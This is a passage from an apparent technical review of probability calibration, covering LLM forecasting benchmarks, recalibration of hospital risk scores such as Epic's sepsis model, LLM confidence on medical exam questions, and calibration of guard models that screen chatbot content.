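| Straight line | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

Alur and colleagues produced the ForecastBench column by correcting the forecast for each question with a map fitted on all the other questions. The fixed slope of √3 did almost as well as that map, and better than a map fitted on an older collection of questions, although the theorem behind √3 does not cover probabilities. When fitted on the other benchmark, Platt scaling lost about half its gain and isotonic regression lost most of it.

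Part of the improvement to 0.1076 may come from the supervisor rather than the slope. Supervision alone scored 0.1125, and 0.1076 is also the complete system's score. Alur and colleagues credit the correction with moving one forecast from 0.497 to 0.381, but a slope of √3 would move it only to 0.495. However, the version that averages the ten log-odds before multiplying them cannot use the supervisor, and it still scored 0.1085.

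The median forecast of human superforecasters scored 0.1110 on the same questions. The difference from 0.1076 could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Stretching also improved the human forecasts. The best slope in hindsight was 1.72 for the human forecasts, almost exactly √3, and 2.27 for the AI system's.

### Where the gain came from

Forecasts between 60% and 80% improved most, followed by those between 20% and 40%, partly because the change in score depends on how far the correction moves a forecast. If a correction turns p into q and q is right, the expected Brier score falls by (q − p)². If p was right, the expected score rises by the same amount. The table shows the effect of a slope of √3 on low forecasts. High forecasts change symmetrically, so 99% becomes 99.965%.

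| Stated | Corrected | Brier score gained or lost | Log loss added if the stated probability was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 33% | 0.0047 | 0.010 |
| 30% | 19% | 0.0127 | 0.037 |
| 20% | 8.3% | 0.0137 | 0.067 |
| 10% | 2.2% | 0.0061 | 0.078 |
| 5% | 0.61% | 0.0019 | 0.063 |
| 1% | 0.035% | 0.0001 | 0.024 |

Correctly adjusting a 20% forecast improves the Brier score about 150 times as much as correctly adjusting a 1% forecast, so the effect of multiplying log odds by √3 at the ends of the scale is an extrapolation, as it was for human crowds. This correction changes a 1% forecast to 0.035%. If the true probability was 1%, the expected Brier score worsens by only about 0.0001, too little to detect with a few hundred questions, but the expected log loss rises from 0.056 to 0.080. An insurer who used the corrected probability would then charge about one twenty-ninth of the fair premium.

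Slopes that score almost the same on ForecastBench can have very different effects on a 1% forecast. Fitting Platt scaling on the benchmark improved the score by only 0.0005 over a slope of √3. Yet the system's best slope, 2.27, turns 1% into 0.003%, while √3 turns it into about 0.035%.

Many ForecastBench questions have near-certain answers, but they are of a few special kinds. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports base rates of 99% for swimming world records surviving and almost zero for tenfold spikes in recorded conflict events. Pushing extreme forecasts closer to 0% or 100% does little harm on such questions, but that is not evidence that it would be safe for a 1% forecast of a coup. The correction probably went too far even for Cielo's record. It raises 97% to 99.8%, which leaves a 0.24% risk of the record falling, but a weekly risk of 0.13%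 adds up to nearly 0.6% over a month, and this month included the Olympic Games.

### The same slope on newer forecasts

A year later, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a paper partly from the same laboratory, applied the slope to forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search. The test used 243 prediction-market questions and 1,344 questions about published data, all released by ForecastBench between May and July 2026, and gave the two groups equal weight. The Brier score rose from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

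The newer test differed from the 2025 test in its model, prompt, search tool, questions, weighting and number of runs behind each forecast, so we can't conclude from the comparison that newer models no longer hedge. Alur and colleagues corrected a combination of ten runs. Yuan and colleagues also describe the forecasts they corrected as an average, but the uncorrected score matches that of a single run. The average of ten runs scored 0.1417, and Yuan and colleagues did not report how the slope changes that score.

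These scores allow an estimate of how much the runs varied. If V is the variance between runs on the same question, a single run scores V worse, on average, than the mean of infinitely many runs, and a mean of ten scores V/10 worse. The gap between one run and ten is therefore 0.9V. For GPT-5.1 the gap was 0.0100, so V was about 0.011 and runs typically deviated from their mean by 10 or 11 percentage points. For o3, the gap of 0.0042 in the earlier test implies about 7 points.

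Averaging several runs removes most of the noise between them, while stretching a single run's forecast away from 50% magnifies it. Near 50%, stretching with a slope of √3 triples the variance. For example, a hedging model might forecast 52% on half its runs and 72% on the other half for an event with a 70% chance.

- The average is 62%. Stretching it gives 70%, which is exactly right.
- Stretching the single runs gives 53% and 84%. Their expected Brier score, over and above the unavoidable part, rises from 0.016 to 0.023.

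The correction therefore improves the model's forecasts when its developers average its runs and worsens them when they don't. Another check by Yuan and colleagues fits this explanation. They asked separately for the probability that each event would happen and the probability that it wouldn't. The two should add up to 100%, but the mean squared gap from that total was 0.047. Averaging ten runs cut the gap to 0.011, whereas stretching single runs raised it to 0.076.

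The prompt is a less likely explanation. It included a warning that the score would penalise overconfidence, which should make GPT-5.1's forecasts more cautious and stretching more useful. Leaked answers could have helped the correction in the earlier test. A search for old news sometimes returns a page that has since been updated, and a model given hints of the outcome will be right more often than its stated probabilities imply. It then looks too cautious, even if it would be well calibrated without the hints. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results contained leaked information. Yuan and colleagues filtered pages by both publication date and last update, but they don't report a comparable estimate.

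Chance may also explain part of the difference. For a forecast of 20%, the correction improves the Brier score by 0.03 if the event doesn't happen and worsens it by 0.20 if it does. If the change has a standard deviation of 0.07 per question, which is a rough guess, the standard error is about 0.003 in the first study and 0.0025 in the second. The improvement of 0.0064 in the first study would then be about two standard errors, and the worsening of 0.0025 in the second would be only one. Neither study reports the uncertainty in the effect of the slope alone.

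Some milder changes in the other direction helped slightly. Scaling every probability towards zero lowered the score by 1.2%, and pulling each forecast towards the average for a group of related questions lowered it by 0.9%. Yuan and colleagues got a much larger gain of 9.3% from a small language model that reads the reasoning behind the forecasts in such a group and revises them together. Without the reasoning, the gain shrank to 2.7%. Any adjustment based only on the stated probability would therefore leave much of the error in place.

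### Fitted slopes and offsets for each source

Developers with enough resolved questions can fit their own slope and intercept instead of borrowing them. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) fitted Platt scaling on 1,917 questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, then tested it on 1,614 later questions from the same two platforms and on 3,208 from another market, Kalshi.

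| Model | Test questions | Brier score: before / after | ECE: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Metaculus and Polymarket | 0.146 / 0.129 | 0.104 / 0.034 |
| Qwen3-32B | Metaculus and Polymarket | 0.158 / 0.142 | 0.111 / 0.079 |
| Qwen3-32B | Kalshi | 0.238 / 0.251 | 0.097 / 0.148 |
| Qwen3-8B | Metaculus and Polymarket | 0.185 / 0.151 | 0.164 / 0.094 |
| Qwen3-8B | Kalshi | 0.258 / 0.258 | 0.116 / 0.146 |

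Platt scaling still worked after a few months, but not on another platform. The intercept is a plausible cause, as it was for the language models that graded answers. On Metaculus and Polymarket, the correction brought quite different models to almost the same accuracy, 82% to 83%. That would happen if most of the events did not occur and the correction pushed nearly all forecasts below 50%. On Kalshi, where Qwen3-32B's uncorrected forecasts fell on the right side of 50% only 61% of the time, such a push would make the forecasts worse.

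Before correction, these forecasts were overconfident rather than hedged, even though some came from models as recent as o3. Dai and colleagues only asked each model for a probability, while the Bridgewater system searched the news and combined ten runs, so hedging may depend as much on the system around a model as on the model. Their method trains a one-billion-parameter language model that takes both the question and the forecast as input. Unlike Platt scaling, it can adjust the same stated probability differently for different questions. On Kalshi, it improved Qwen3-32B's Brier score to 0.228 and its ECE to 0.059.

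Murphy takes a middle course and adds an offset for each of ForecastBench's nine sources:

log-odds(q) = a · log-odds(p) + b + δₛ.

All sources share a and b, but each source s has its own offset δₛ, with a penalty on large offsets to limit overfitting. Murphy observed that forecasts tended to be overconfident on Polymarket and underconfident on DBnomics, a collection of published statistics. An offset is an odd remedy for this because it moves all of a source's forecasts in the same direction. It can correct forecasts that are too high or too low overall, but correcting overconfidence on one source and underconfidence on another would require different slopes.

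The offsets can give each source its own reference point. Only about 1% of the chess players in ForecastBench's questions raise their rating by 1% or more within the period asked about. If the forecast for one player is 5%, stretching it away from 50% lowers it to 0.6%, while stretching it away from 1% raises it to 15%. With a slope of √3 and b at zero, Murphy's formula needs an offset of about 3.4 to reach 15%. The offset doesn't help with questions from a new source, because there are no resolved cases to fit it on.

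Murphy reports modest gains on the Brier Index, defined as 100 · (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. In preliminary tests on Kimi K2.5, ordinary Platt scaling added 1.5 points when the system had no market prices, and the version with offsets added 1.8. When the prompt included market prices, the gains were 0.7 and 1.0. A rise from 70 to 71.8 corresponds to a fall in Brier score from 0.090 to 0.080. On the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, Murphy found no clear overall gain from calibration. Even these results may overstate the benefit, because the fitting data could include the same question with a different deadline.

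### Capping forecasts

Capping forecasts limits the penalty for confident mistakes and requires no fitting. Murphy's system raises submitted probabilities below 2% to 2% and lowers those above 98% to 98%. The log loss on a single question therefore cannot exceed about 3.9, provided no later step makes the forecast more extreme. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 afterwards, for example, would turn 2% into 0.12%.

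Whether the cap improves the average score depends on how often extreme forecasts are wrong. Take all the forecasts of 0.1%, and let f be the share of these events that happen. Replacing 0.1% with 2% lowers the expected log loss if

f · ln(0.02 / 0.001) > (1 − f) · ln(0.999 / 0.98),

that is, if f is above 0.64%. For the Brier score the break-even point is halfway between the two forecasts, at 1.05%. A cap therefore pays off in log loss when the true rate is more than about six times the stated one. If 0.1% is right, the cap adds about 0.016 to the expected log loss.

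Capping also discards information, because forecasts of 0.01% and 1.9% both become 2%, and no later recalibration can separate them. The version of Platt scaling that Dai and colleagues used has a similar effect, because it takes the probability as input instead of the log-odds and so gives nearly the same output for 0.01% as for 1%. Either method makes the forecasts useless for a decision with a threshold of 0.1%.

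### More capable models and series that stop growing

All these scores come from yes-or-no questions, but someone planning hospital capacity needs a forecast of the whole distribution of possible case counts. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), a study from the Forecasting Research Institute, found that more capable models did worse on some tasks that call for such forecasts.

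The study tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and ranked them by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Each model read the history of a series and stated the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of its future value. The study scored these forecasts with the CRPS, which adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold. The table shows the rank correlation between capability and accuracy. A negative number means that more capable models made worse forecasts.

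| Series | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Computer strategy game, shortest horizon | +0.67 |
| Computer strategy game, longest horizon | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics, growing and then falling | −0.62 |
| Simulated straight-line growth, then a drop | +0.61 |
| Covid-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| US house prices from the end of 2005, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 hyperinflations, 12 to 48 months ahead | −0.59 |
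| Measles in US states, 1928–1962, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962, 16 weeks ahead | −0.42 |

In the simulated series, capable models lost their usual advantage when growth was faster than linear and then broke off. They still did better when a drop followed linear growth. A series that grows by 5% a step would be about 28,000 times as large after 210 steps, the longest horizon in the simulation. A model that detects the growth rate and extends it therefore makes a much larger error when the epidemic peaks than a model that misses the pattern. Influenza, whose seasons grow less explosively, showed no such reversal.

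The errors were concentrated in the 90th percentile. Merrill and colleagues scored each percentile separately with the pinball loss, which for the 90th is

0.1 · (forecast − outcome) if the outcome is lower, and 0.9 · (outcome − forecast) if it is higher.

For the four strategy-game quantities that often decline, such as treasury and territory, the correlation for the 90th percentile fell from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest. For measles it fell from +0.63 to −0.44. The 10th percentile changed little in either case. Capable models raised their upper estimates in line with the growth but left their lower ones almost unchanged.

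The higher estimates were nevertheless better calibrated. Outcomes should fall below the 90th percentile 90% of the time. At 16 weeks, measles outcomes did so only 21% of the time on average across the models, and more capable models came closer to 90%. Merrill and colleagues attribute the poor CRPS to routine seasons in which the outcome stayed far below the raised estimate. But nearly four in five outcomes exceeded the 90th percentile, so most estimates were too low, and a minority of huge overestimates must have driven the average CRPS. A few models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases, against about 400 for some of the best. The ranking of models therefore depends on whether one counts how often the outcome exceeds the estimate or measures how far the estimate misses.

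The evidence is uneven. The 95% interval for the strategy-game correlation runs from −0.72 to −0.02, and many of the 28 models compared are closely related. Using only the most capable model from each of 16 release families strengthened the correlation to −0.68. The researchers chose the Covid-19, housing and hyperinflation series because their growth had stopped. This penalises forecasters that treated continued growth as a serious possibility, much as scoring only extreme outcomes rewards exaggeration. The researchers did not select the measles seasons or the games this way. In most of the time-series tests, the models were also given only numbers and used as little reasoning as their settings allowed, though enabling extended reasoning in three of the strongest models barely changed the measles results at long horizons.

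Telling the models what the data represented sometimes helped. Naming the country and start date raised the correlation for Covid-19 from −0.49 to +0.39, but similar information made no difference for hyperinflation. The models identified the inflationary crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the failure. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform could stabilise Brazilian prices, but still followed the trend and gave a median forecast about seven million times too high.

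Post-training probably contributes. Merrill and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 on 100 simulated epidemics. At the longest horizon, post-training made the CRPS at least ten times worse on 41% of the series for the 70-billion-parameter model and on 63% for the 405-billion-parameter model. Post-training had no such effect on series with straight-line growth and no crash.

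A benchmark of yes-or-no questions would not have revealed this. Asked whether cases will exceed 1,000, a forecaster whose 90th percentile is 10 million may give almost the same probability as one whose 90th percentile is 10,000. The Brier score can never exceed 1, however extreme the 90th percentile is, whereas the CRPS also adds up the error at every threshold from 10,000 to 10 million. When Merrill and colleagues derived yes-or-no forecasts from the same percentiles in the strategy game, capability correlated with accuracy at +0.50 by the Brier score and −0.51 by the CRPS.

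They recommend that benchmarks use either the CRPS or Brier scores at several high thresholds. Their measles results suggest that the thresholds must be very high. They tried nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual cases, and at 16 weeks more capable models did better at every one. The penalty for the overestimates must therefore come mostly from thresholds above the 90th percentile, at case numbers that few or none of the seasons reached.

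## Hospital risk scores used in a new place or a later year

A clinical risk score turns a patient's age, test results and other measurements into the probability of an outcome such as death or infection. Many scores are logistic regressions, which multiply each measurement by a coefficient, add the products to an intercept, and treat the sum z as the log-odds of the outcome. Doctors often use a score at a hospital other than the one where it was developed, or years later. Hospitals usually learn each patient's outcome within weeks, so medical statisticians have been able to measure the errors in the predicted probabilities and compare ways to correct them.

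### Three ways to update a score

*A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017) orders the usual ways of updating a risk score by how many parameters a hospital must estimate from its own patients.

| Repair | New log-odds | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Change the intercept | z + a | 1 |
| Change intercept and slope | a + b·z | 2 |
| Refit the model | new intercept and a new coefficient for every predictor | 1 + number of predictors |

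The first repair has the same form as the base-rate correction, but the hospital estimates *a* from local outcomes instead of calculating it from two base rates. The second is Platt scaling. Neither changes how patients rank by predicted risk as long as *b* is positive, but refitting can.

In one of their examples, the fitted intercept was far from the calculated one. The model estimated the probability that a prostate cancer was indolent. The cancer was indolent in 20% of the 409 clinic patients used to develop the model, and in 49% of 278 men from a Dutch screening programme. These base rates imply a shift of 1.37 in log-odds, but the fitted shift was 2.58, which multiplies the odds by 13 and turns a stated 10% into 60%. The screened men evidently differed from the clinic patients in more than their base rate. The slope was 1.01 and needed no change.

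By contrast, a model of death after brain injury made predictions that were not extreme enough, with a slope of 1.25. Its intercept was almost exactly right even though mortality was about ten percentage points higher in the new patients, because their measurements already accounted for the higher risk. Changing both the intercept and the slope turns a predicted risk of 5% into 2.8% and one of 95% into 97.8%.

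### How many local events each repair needs

For a rare outcome, the standard error of a fitted intercept is roughly 1/√E, where E is the number of local events. With 25 events, the 95% margin is about 0.4, or a factor of 1.5 in the odds. With 100 events, it is 0.2, or a factor of 1.2.

The standard error of the slope is roughly 1/(σ√E), where σ is the standard deviation of z among the patients. If z is normally distributed with σ = 1, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76, then with 100 events the slope also has a margin of 0.2. This hardly matters for patients with typical values of z, but for a patient three log-odds units away, it changes the odds by a factor of 1.8 in either direction. A hundred events can therefore be enough to estimate the average risk fairly well while the extreme risks remain uncertain.

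Refitting needs more data, and the amount grows with the number of predictors. The prostate model had seven predictors and the new sample had 136 men with indolent cancer, about 19 for each predictor. Even so, Vergouwe and colleagues estimated that the refitted model would have a slope of 0.86 in further patients, so its predictions would be too extreme. With only the first 100 men, the estimated slope was 0.76. If nothing else is wrong, outcomes given a 99% chance would occur 98% of the time with the first slope and 97% with the second, so the chance of error would be two or three times the stated 1%.

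They choose between the repairs by using a sequence of likelihood ratio tests to check whether a more flexible model improves the fit to the local data by more than chance would.

1. Compare the refitted model with the original. If it is not significantly better, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare it with the version that has a new intercept. If it is not significantly better, change only the intercept.
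3. Otherwise, compare it with the version that has a new intercept and slope. If it is not significantly better, use that version; if it is, refit.

For the prostate model, the first test gave p < 0.001 and the second p = 0.40, so the procedure changed only the intercept. For the brain injury model, with 822 patients and 281 deaths, all three tests were significant and the procedure refitted the model. Refitting raised the AUROC only from 0.84 to 0.85.

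Keeping the old model does not show that it is right. In a third example, on serious infections in children with fever, the procedure chose refitting when applied to the full sample of 2,019 children, but kept the original model in 65% of small random samples from that group. The tests also measure fit over all patients, so a large error in a small high-risk group may not affect the result.

Hospitals that update a model repeatedly may do better with the simpler repairs. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that every strategy beat leaving the model alone. It also found that refitting and the sequence of tests never outperformed changing the intercept, with or without the slope, and often needed far more data to match it.

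### The average and the extremes

A new intercept makes the average prediction equal to the local event rate, but it can make predictions worse for patients at one end of the risk range. *Perioperative risk scores* describes models that are reliable at medium risk but predict a risk of nearly 100% where 75% of patients have the outcome, and nearly 0% where 25% do. The table shows 1,000 invented patients for whom a score with this kind of fault also overpredicts on average, predicting 83 events when 59 occur.

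| Patients | Stated risk | Observed | After new intercept | After new intercept and slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1% | 2% | 0.45% | 2.0% |
| 150 | 20% | 12% | 10% | 12% |
| 50 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 51% |

The new intercept lowers the predicted risk for every patient, including the 800 whose predicted risk was already too low. Their predicted risk falls from half their true risk to less than a quarter of it.

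A model in *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* predicts which thyroid cancers will resist treatment with radioactive iodine. In patients from outside the development data, it ranked risk well, with an AUROC close to 0.90, but it predicted about 163 cases for every 100 that occurred, and its calibration slope was 0.304. Before any change to the intercept, that slope turns a predicted 99% into 80% and a predicted 1% into 20%. A new intercept alone would not have corrected the probabilities.

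Adding a slope works in the invented example because the errors happen to lie almost on a straight line in log-odds. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* warns that simple updates run into difficulty when the effects of predictors have changed and the miscalibration varies across the range of risk. Researchers may then have to refit the model. Refitting is the most able to correct predictions at the extremes, but it also makes predictions too extreme when local events are scarce.

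### Nine years of drift in veterans' hospitals

The clearest study of drift over time is *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017). Davis, Lasko and colleagues built seven models to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in patients already in hospital. They used 2003 admissions to Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals across the United States. The models included logistic regressions, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a neural network. They then tested the unchanged models on each of the next nine years.

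Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) report in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that all seven models maintained their discrimination, with an AUROC of roughly 0.75, while the share of admissions with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. All seven overpredicted risk. The overprediction grew over the years for the regressions but stayed small and stable for the random forest and the neural network. Those two models also remained calibrated over ranges of risk that covered more of the patients than was the case for the regressions.

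Subtracting 0.23 from the log-odds would have corrected every model if the lower incidence had been the only change. But the patients also became older, more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes, and their medication changed. Davis and colleagues linked the growing overprediction mainly to the falling incidence. They linked the differences between models to changes in how strongly each predictor was associated with injury. A new intercept can correct for the lower incidence but not for the changed associations.

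A correction to a risk score can go out of date. Van Calster and colleagues cite the record of EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Between the start and end of that period, its average predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Adjusting the intercept to match the observed rate at the start would have lowered the average prediction at the end only to about 5.6%, still twice the observed rate.

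Random forests and neural networks probably do not always drift less than logistic regression. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* reviews a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression kept a calibration slope near 1 in later years, while random forests and boosted trees had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. Deep neural networks underestimated risk in the highest-risk tenths of patients. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a review, concludes that using few predictors and recalibrating locally matter more in new hospitals than a complex architecture. Davis and colleagues recommend updating models when performance starts to drop quickly, rather than only on a fixed yearly schedule.

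### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software, released a score that warns of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the score on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis.

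The AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6 on the scale from 0 to 100, the score raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalisations but missed 1,709 (67%) of the septic patients. Sepsis occurred in 12% of the hospitalisations with an alert and 5% of those without one. The score was also poorly calibrated, which a recalibration map could have corrected without ranking the missed patients any higher relative to the others.

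Epic's own results were better partly because it labeled sepsis differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan researchers considered too imprecise. A score calibrated for one definition of an outcome can be miscalibrated for another, even in the same patients.

Epic replaced the regression with a model built from decision trees, and each hospital system can tune it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four systems that had all tuned it. The new model ranked patients better, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients.

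The scale still varied. For each system, the researchers found the score that would catch 60% of septic patients.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% | Sepsis after scores above it | Sepsis in visits that stayed below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 2% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 3% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 14% | 1% |
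| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 24% | 1% |

The fifth column gives the share of scores above the threshold, with a new score every 15 minutes, that were followed by sepsis at some point in the stay. As a rough check, if the score were a calibrated percentage, at least 37% of the scores above 37 at Emory should have preceded sepsis, but only 14% did. MetroHealth also fell well short, with 24% instead of at least 35%, while Michigan and Oregon came close. Even after local tuning, high scores seem to have overstated the risk in two of the four systems.

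Other possible explanations are that Epic's score reflects risk but isn't meant as a literal percentage, and that the hospitals tuned it to a different definition of sepsis. The lower end of the score is harder to judge because sepsis was rare to begin with. Sepsis rates below the threshold were low, but at Michigan staying below it only halved the risk.

The 60% also leaves out patients whom the score could not have helped. The model is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria before then. These patients made up 30% of septic patients at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers the share caught there from 60% to 42%. False alarms also remained common. Staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts for each one that preceded sepsis within 12 hours.

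### When a warning changes the outcome

Suppose 100 patients have a correct risk score of 40%, and the alarm threshold is 30%. Staff treat all of them early, which prevents half of the 40 events expected without treatment. The records show only 20 events, so recalibration the next year lowers the score for such patients to 20%. The alarm no longer sounds for them, staff stop treating them early, and 40 of every 100 have the event.

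The original score accurately estimated risk without treatment, and recalibration turned it into an accurate estimate of risk with treatment. An ordinary reliability diagram doesn't reveal this difference because it can't distinguish a false alarm from an event that treatment prevented. Staff act on high scores but not low ones, so the distortion is greatest among high-risk patients, and recalibration then flattens the slope of a score that was never overconfident.

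Warnings can also create positive labels. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both a body fluid culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt both orders. If the patient's organs are failing for some other reason, the case then counts as sepsis and the alert as correct. This makes the score look more accurate, whereas successful treatment makes it look less accurate.

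They consider a large distortion unlikely, because the recorded incidence of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived and all four systems had already used alerts from the old one. But a stable total is weak evidence, because prevented cases or fewer labels elsewhere could have offset extra labels among high-scoring patients. Running the new score without showing it to staff would have kept its alerts from influencing the labels, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for care.

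A simulation described in ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) used 130,000 intensive-care admissions to test models that predicted death or kidney injury within five days. Acting on the predictions degraded both these models and others trained on the same records, and retraining on those records made performance worse. Retraining, the usual remedy for drift, can therefore add to it unless the records show who received treatment because of a warning and the new model accounts for this. Even then, the hospital needs records of comparable patients who did not receive the treatment, and it will have none for the highest-risk patients if staff treat everyone above the threshold.

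### Language models on medical questions

Language models can also state how sure they are of a diagnosis or treatment. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and asked for an answer and a confidence. They then replaced the correct option in each question with "insufficient information", which counted as the right choice. The rate of "confident errors" is the share of all questions that a model answered wrongly with more than 80% confidence.

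| Model | Original: right / stated | Original: confident errors | Answer removed: right / stated | Answer removed: confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% / 81% | 3% | 19% / 69% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 78% / 91% | 18% | 38% / 86% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% / 90% | 25% | 37% / 87% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% / 91% | 22% | 16% / 97% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% / 99% | 50% | 24% / 99.8% | 76% |

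A recalibration map fitted on the original questions would hardly change GPT-5's confidence, since its average confidence was already close to its accuracy. But GPT-5 was overconfident by 50 percentage points on the altered questions, which had the correct options removed. Mistral's confidence also poorly separated right answers from wrong ones. Nearly all its wrong answers had more than 80% confidence, so a map could do little more than assign 50% to every answer, which would be twice Mistral's accuracy on the altered questions.

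The altered questions often contain enough clinical information to show that none of the remaining treatments or diagnoses is right, so "insufficient information" is not quite correct either. A model might reasonably pick the nearest option, but not with 97% confidence. The exam questions also have fixed answers and no patients, so they do not show whether sepsis would occur in 2% of the patients to whom a language model assigns a 2% risk.

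Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings to the original questions saying that clinical details might be missing. The strongest warning cut confident errors from 25% to 16% for GPT-4o-mini and from 18% to 13% for GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that the warnings did not meaningfully help, and average confidence fell by a few points at most. A modest reduction in confidence can move many answers below an 80% threshold, so confident errors can fall considerably while calibration barely changes. For GPT-4o-mini, the gap between average confidence and accuracy shrank only from 20 points to 18.

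## Classifiers that screen AI inputs and outputs for harm

A company that screens the messages sent to its chatbot rarely learns which of the messages it let through were harmful, because nobody checks most of them. It therefore has to judge its classifier on test sets, which contain a far larger share of harmful messages than real traffic does. The people it wants to stop can also change what they write in response to the classifier.

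### From a score to a decision

A guard model is a classifier, usually a language model, that labels a user's request to an AI system or the system's answer as safe or unsafe. It computes scores for the tokens "safe" and "unsafe", and a softmax over those two scores gives the probability of harm. If this probability exceeds a threshold, the operator blocks the text or sends it to a person.

A lower threshold catches more harm but also blocks more harmless requests. This trade-off depends on the kind of harm. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports that raising the threshold hardly changed how many harmful requests from one collection got an answer, but let through many more from another.

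With calibrated probabilities, an operator could set the threshold based on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Operators typically choose a false-positive rate instead, which is the share of harmless texts they are willing to flag, and set the threshold so that this share of a sample of harmless texts scores above it. This method works with uncalibrated scores, but only if the sample resembles the harmless texts that arrive later.

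Harmful requests are a small minority of real chatbot traffic. F1, the usual measure of guard models, depends on how common harmful texts are in the test data. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful texts that are flagged). A guard that flags 90% of harmful texts and 1% of harmless ones has an F1 of 94% if half the texts are harmful. If 1 in 1,000 is harmful, the same guard's false alarms outnumber its correct flags by eleven to one, and its F1 is 15%.

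### How well calibrated guard models are

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang et al., 2024) tested nine open guard models on 12 datasets of prompts and answers. The share of harmful cases in the seven main prompt datasets ranged from 13% to 100%. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) of any guard was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on answers. Several guards gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence.

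On harmful requests disguised to get past safety measures, a guard called WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. Overconfidence, which Liu and colleagues emphasise, can explain only part of that ECE. F1 equals 2t / (2t + e), where t is the number of harmful cases caught and e is the number of false positives and false negatives combined. An F1 of 92.8% therefore means that e = 0.155t, so at most 13.4% of all verdicts were wrong. Overconfidence cannot add more to ECE than this error rate, because confidence cannot exceed 100% and so cannot exceed a bin's accuracy by more than the bin's error rate. If both figures describe the same verdicts, at least 21 points of the ECE came from bins where WildGuard was underconfident.

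Liu and colleagues tried three corrections. For the first, they fitted a temperature on 450 prompts, many of which sound dangerous but are harmless, and used it everywhere. The other two need no labels and shift all the log-odds by a constant. Contextual calibration subtracts the log-odds the guard gives to an empty input. Batch calibration subtracts the log-odds of the guard's average prediction over a batch of texts. The table shows ECE averaged over six guards for prompts and nine for answers.

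| Correction | Ordinary prompts | Disguised prompts | Ordinary answers | Answers to disguised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 50.8% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Temperature scaling | 20.5% | 49.1% | 19.8% | 18.1% |
| Contextual calibration | 21.5% | 43.9% | 26.4% | 24.6% |
| Batch calibration | 25.7% | 54.2% | 21.4% | 17.9% |

Contextual calibration helped most on disguised prompts, and it improved five of the six guards on ordinary ones. WildGuard was the exception, and its results suggest why the method is risky in real traffic. WildGuard gives an empty input a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of harm by 199, which raises a 2% probability of harm to 80%. This cut WildGuard's ECE from 6.3% to 0.1% on a collection of only harmful prompts, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on one where 69% of the prompts were harmless.

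Batch calibration has a similar fault, because it maps the guard's average prediction to 50%. If a guard correctly estimated an average risk of 0.1% across some traffic, the correction would raise a prediction of 0.5% to 83%.

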